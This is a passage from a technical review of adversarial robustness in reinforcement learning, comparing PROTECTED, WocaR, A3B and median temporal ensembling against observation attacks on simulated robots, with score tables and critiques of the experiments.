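PROTECTED used five policies on the robots. Training the first took 5 million steps on Ant and 2.5 million on the other robots. Each later policy started from the one before it and trained for half as many steps as the first, so the full set needed 15 million steps on Ant and 7.5 million on the others. Liu and colleagues report that its running time was about twice that of PA-ATLA or WocaR.

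| Task | WocaR, no attack | PROTECTED, no attack | WocaR, PA-AD | PROTECTED, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

The unattacked score rose by 52 per cent on Walker2d and 18 per cent on HalfCheetah, but by only 1 to 3 per cent on Hopper and Ant. But under the learned attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, PROTECTED scored lower than WocaR on HalfCheetah (5,089 against 5,365).

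Feedback from earlier episodes gives PROTECTED information that the other methods lack. To test how much this matters, Liu and colleagues ran the same bandit over a set of ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR agents. On Walker2d, that set scored 4,193 without an attack and 3,158 under PA-AD, so most of the gain on that robot comes from the quality of the new policies. Training each policy to differ from the others may keep it from getting stuck in the same poor solution. WocaR also occasionally produced good policies. The best of its 21 Walker2d agents scored 4,239 under PA-AD, far above the median of 2,722.

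Liu and colleagues tested each defense against the strongest of 108 trained attackers. That is thorough for 2024, but Andam and colleagues later used more than twenty times as many. The appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper lists different PA-AD medians for PROTECTED, 4,239 on Walker2d and 4,273 on Ant. These medians and their standard deviations match those of WocaR's best runs, so they are probably copying errors.

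### Attacks that switch on and off

Liu and colleagues also tested PROTECTED on Ant against attackers that alternate between a PA-AD attack and no attack. One attacker alternated with a regular period, which they varied from 1,000 episodes down to 100. The other switched with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 every 50 episodes. PROTECTED earned a higher average reward than two baselines in every setting, and its lead grew when switches were more frequent. The probabilities of its five policies shifted noticeably during each period of the regular attack.

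These tests show that PROTECTED does well under such attacks, but they don't show that adapting is the reason. On Ant, it beat WocaR both with and without PA-AD, so it would probably have led even if it had never changed its probabilities. A better control would have frozen the probabilities after the first period.

The attacks also switch much more slowly than in other threat models. Fifty episodes of 1,000 steps are 50,000 steps, whereas a coupled attacker with ε̄ = ε/5 can reverse its perturbation in ten steps. Liu and colleagues did not test coupled perturbations. If an attacker pushes up for half of every episode and down for the other half, the pattern is the same in each episode, so the bandit can only pick the policy that performs best against the whole pattern. Only the chosen policy can react within an episode, and on Hopper and Walker2d these policies had no memory.

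EXP3 also adapts slowly after a long stable period because it never discounts old rewards. In the example with A1 and A2, 500 episodes of upward drift give A1 a lead of 750,000 points on average. Once the drift reverses, A2 gains 1,500 points per episode on A1, so it needs another 500 episodes to catch up.

A bandit can respond faster if it gives less weight to older results. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) uses such a bandit for a drone that must avoid moving obstacles while an attacker distorts its observations. Panda and Guo train several policies against opponents that interfere with the drone's actions to different degrees. To switch between policies, they use discounted Thompson sampling, which records how often each policy has succeeded, draws a plausible success rate for each from that record, and plays the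 policy with the highest draw. In that record, with a discount of 0.9, for example, a result from 20 rounds ago has 12 per cent of the weight of a new one. In simulation, the drone flew shorter paths and had more conflict-free flights than with robust methods that do not adapt.

### Opponents that react

Regret is calculated as if the attacker's moves would stay the same whatever the agent did, which is wrong when the attacker responds to the agent's choices. Suppose the agent always plays A2 and the attacker always answers with upward drift, which limits the agent's return to 1,500 per episode. A1 would return 3,000 against the same drift, so the agent's regret is 1,500 per episode. But if the agent had played A1, the attacker would have answered with downward drift and limited the return to 1,000, so A2 was the better choice.

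*Policy regret* takes the opponent's response into account, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies algorithms that keep it low. In one experiment, a learner chooses among six rules for classifying handwritten digits, while an opponent controls which digits it sees. The learner tries to match the best single rule, measured on the digits the opponent would eventually choose in response to that rule. In a separate set of simulated games, policy regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrank towards zero. PROTECTED's guarantee doesn't cover opponents that respond to the learner, although Liu and colleagues describe how to train a fixed attacker against an agent that adapts.

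### When the first episode matters

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, object that PROTECTED learns only after a complete episode. A self-driving car, for example, can't use hundreds of trial runs against an attacker if one of them ends in a crash. They tested PROTECTED without adaptation, as it would perform in its first episode. The table compares those scores with the published ones and with those of A3B, their own method.

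| Task | PROTECTED, no attack | Without adaptation, no attack | PROTECTED, PA-AD | Without adaptation, PA-AD | A3B, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,573 | 2,896 | 2,210 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d | 6,319 | 5,019 | 5,803 | 4,480 | 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,095 | 4,777 | 4,411 | 2,331 | 4,478 |
| Ant | 5,769 | 4,620 | 4,312 | 3,103 | 3,205 |

Without adaptation, PROTECTED lost between 23 and 47 per cent of its reward under the PA-AD attack. In the same tests, it still beat WocaR on Walker2d and Ant, but not on Hopper or HalfCheetah. Ten episodes of adaptation were enough to make the agent robust on Ant and Hopper, but not on Walker2d. PROTECTED is therefore better suited to machines that can fail without serious consequences and try again, such as sorting robots.

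A3B trains the agent to account for the possibility that its reading is false. For each reading, it considers the true states within ε and weights each by how attractive that reading would be to an attacker in that state. A state gets little weight if another reading would have changed the agent's action far more, because the attacker would probably have sent that one instead. The agent then learns to avoid actions that would earn much less reward in the states that remain plausible.

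This reasoning assumes that the attacker can send its most harmful reading at every step. A coupled attacker often can't, because it is still moving its perturbation from one extreme to the other, so A3B could dismiss the true state during such an attack. The main version of A3B also uses only the current reading, so it can't detect a drift. Belaire and colleagues describe an extension that uses several readings and needs more computation, but they found it unnecessary in their tests.

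### Comparing predictions made at different times

Some robots already have a way to resist short bursts of false readings. Many robot-arm policies predict a short sequence of actions from each camera image, carry out the first few, and then predict again, so several predictions cover each moment. The robot usually executes their weighted mean. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) replaces the mean with the median, which takes one line of code and no retraining.

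If fewer than half of a set of predictions come from false images, the median stays within the range of the clean predictions, however large the errors are. For example, suppose five of seven predictions of the gripper's next position come from clean images and lie between 10.0 and 10.4 cm, while the other two come from false images and are both 50 cm. The median is one of the clean values, but the mean is about 21.6 cm. Jiang checked 53,704 time steps where fewer than half of the predictions were false. The median never left the clean range, while the mean left it at 81 to 93 per cent of those steps.

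The attacker in these tests falsified several consecutive images out of every seven. With three falsified, the robot's success rate on a task with a can was 33.5 per cent with the mean and 67.5 per cent with the median. The median also helped when some camera images arrived blank, as they might from a faulty driver. With two blank images in every seven, the success rate on the same task fell from 100 to 51 per cent with the mean, and the median raised it to 69 per cent.

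Whether an attack kept the same direction over time mattered even when the median's guarantee held. Jiang replaced the false predictions with the values that pushed the median as far as possible. On a second task, with three corrupted images in every seven, the robot succeeded in 83.5 per cent of episodes when each push was chosen separately and in 65 per cent when the pushes kept the same direction. As with the position controller, a steady push did more harm than a larger push that kept changing direction.

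Smoothing over time has also worked against small errors at every step. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, it was the most reliable defense on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where it raised the robustness score from 0.590 to 0.752 in the hardest setting. Averaging usually beat taking the median, and *RoAd-RL* attributes this to perturbations that correlate over time. But averaging also works better when errors are small, frequent and independent, so this result alone doesn't show that the perturbations were correlated.

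Neither method can remove an error that never changes. If every image shifts the predicted position by the same 3 cm, the mean and the median of the seven predictions are also off by 3 cm. Jiang proves that no rule whose output shifts along with its inputs, as the mean and the median do, can correct such an error. Monitors that raise an alarm when successive predictions disagree also miss it. In Jiang's tests, two of these monitors raised no alarm while the robot failed the task completely.
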